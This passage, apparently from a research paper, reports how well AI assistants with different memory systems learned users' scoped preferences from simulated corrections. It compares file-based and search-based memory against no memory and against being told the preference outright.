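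After four months of corrections, assistants without any memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, little better than the 45.2% expected by chance. File-based memory raised this to 59.2%, while three search-based memory systems stayed at about 50%. Assistants given the user's preference outright chose correctly 99% of the time. Even the best memory system got about 11 of each user's 28 preferences wrong.

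The search-based systems failed mainly because they retrieved the wrong material. In a sample of 334 cases, only 7 of the texts they gave the assistant contained an applicable preference. The rest mostly described the topics of earlier tasks. File-based memory supplied an applicable preference in about half of the sampled cases. But when a user wanted different behaviour at work and in private, assistants with this memory chose correctly in both settings 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory.

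Asking could gain at most roughly the difference between 59% and 99% here, assuming users answered perfectly. Real users would make mistakes, and answering 28 questions would be a burden. Even when assistants chose the right setting, they failed to follow it well in 40% of cases for five of the settings, including terse replies.

The simulated users also differed in how much they wanted the assistant to consult them, and some wanted to be consulted more in one part of their lives than in another. The cost c in the formula is therefore also a preference with a scope. The system can learn about it when a user dismisses three questions in a row, but not when a user deletes a greeting.
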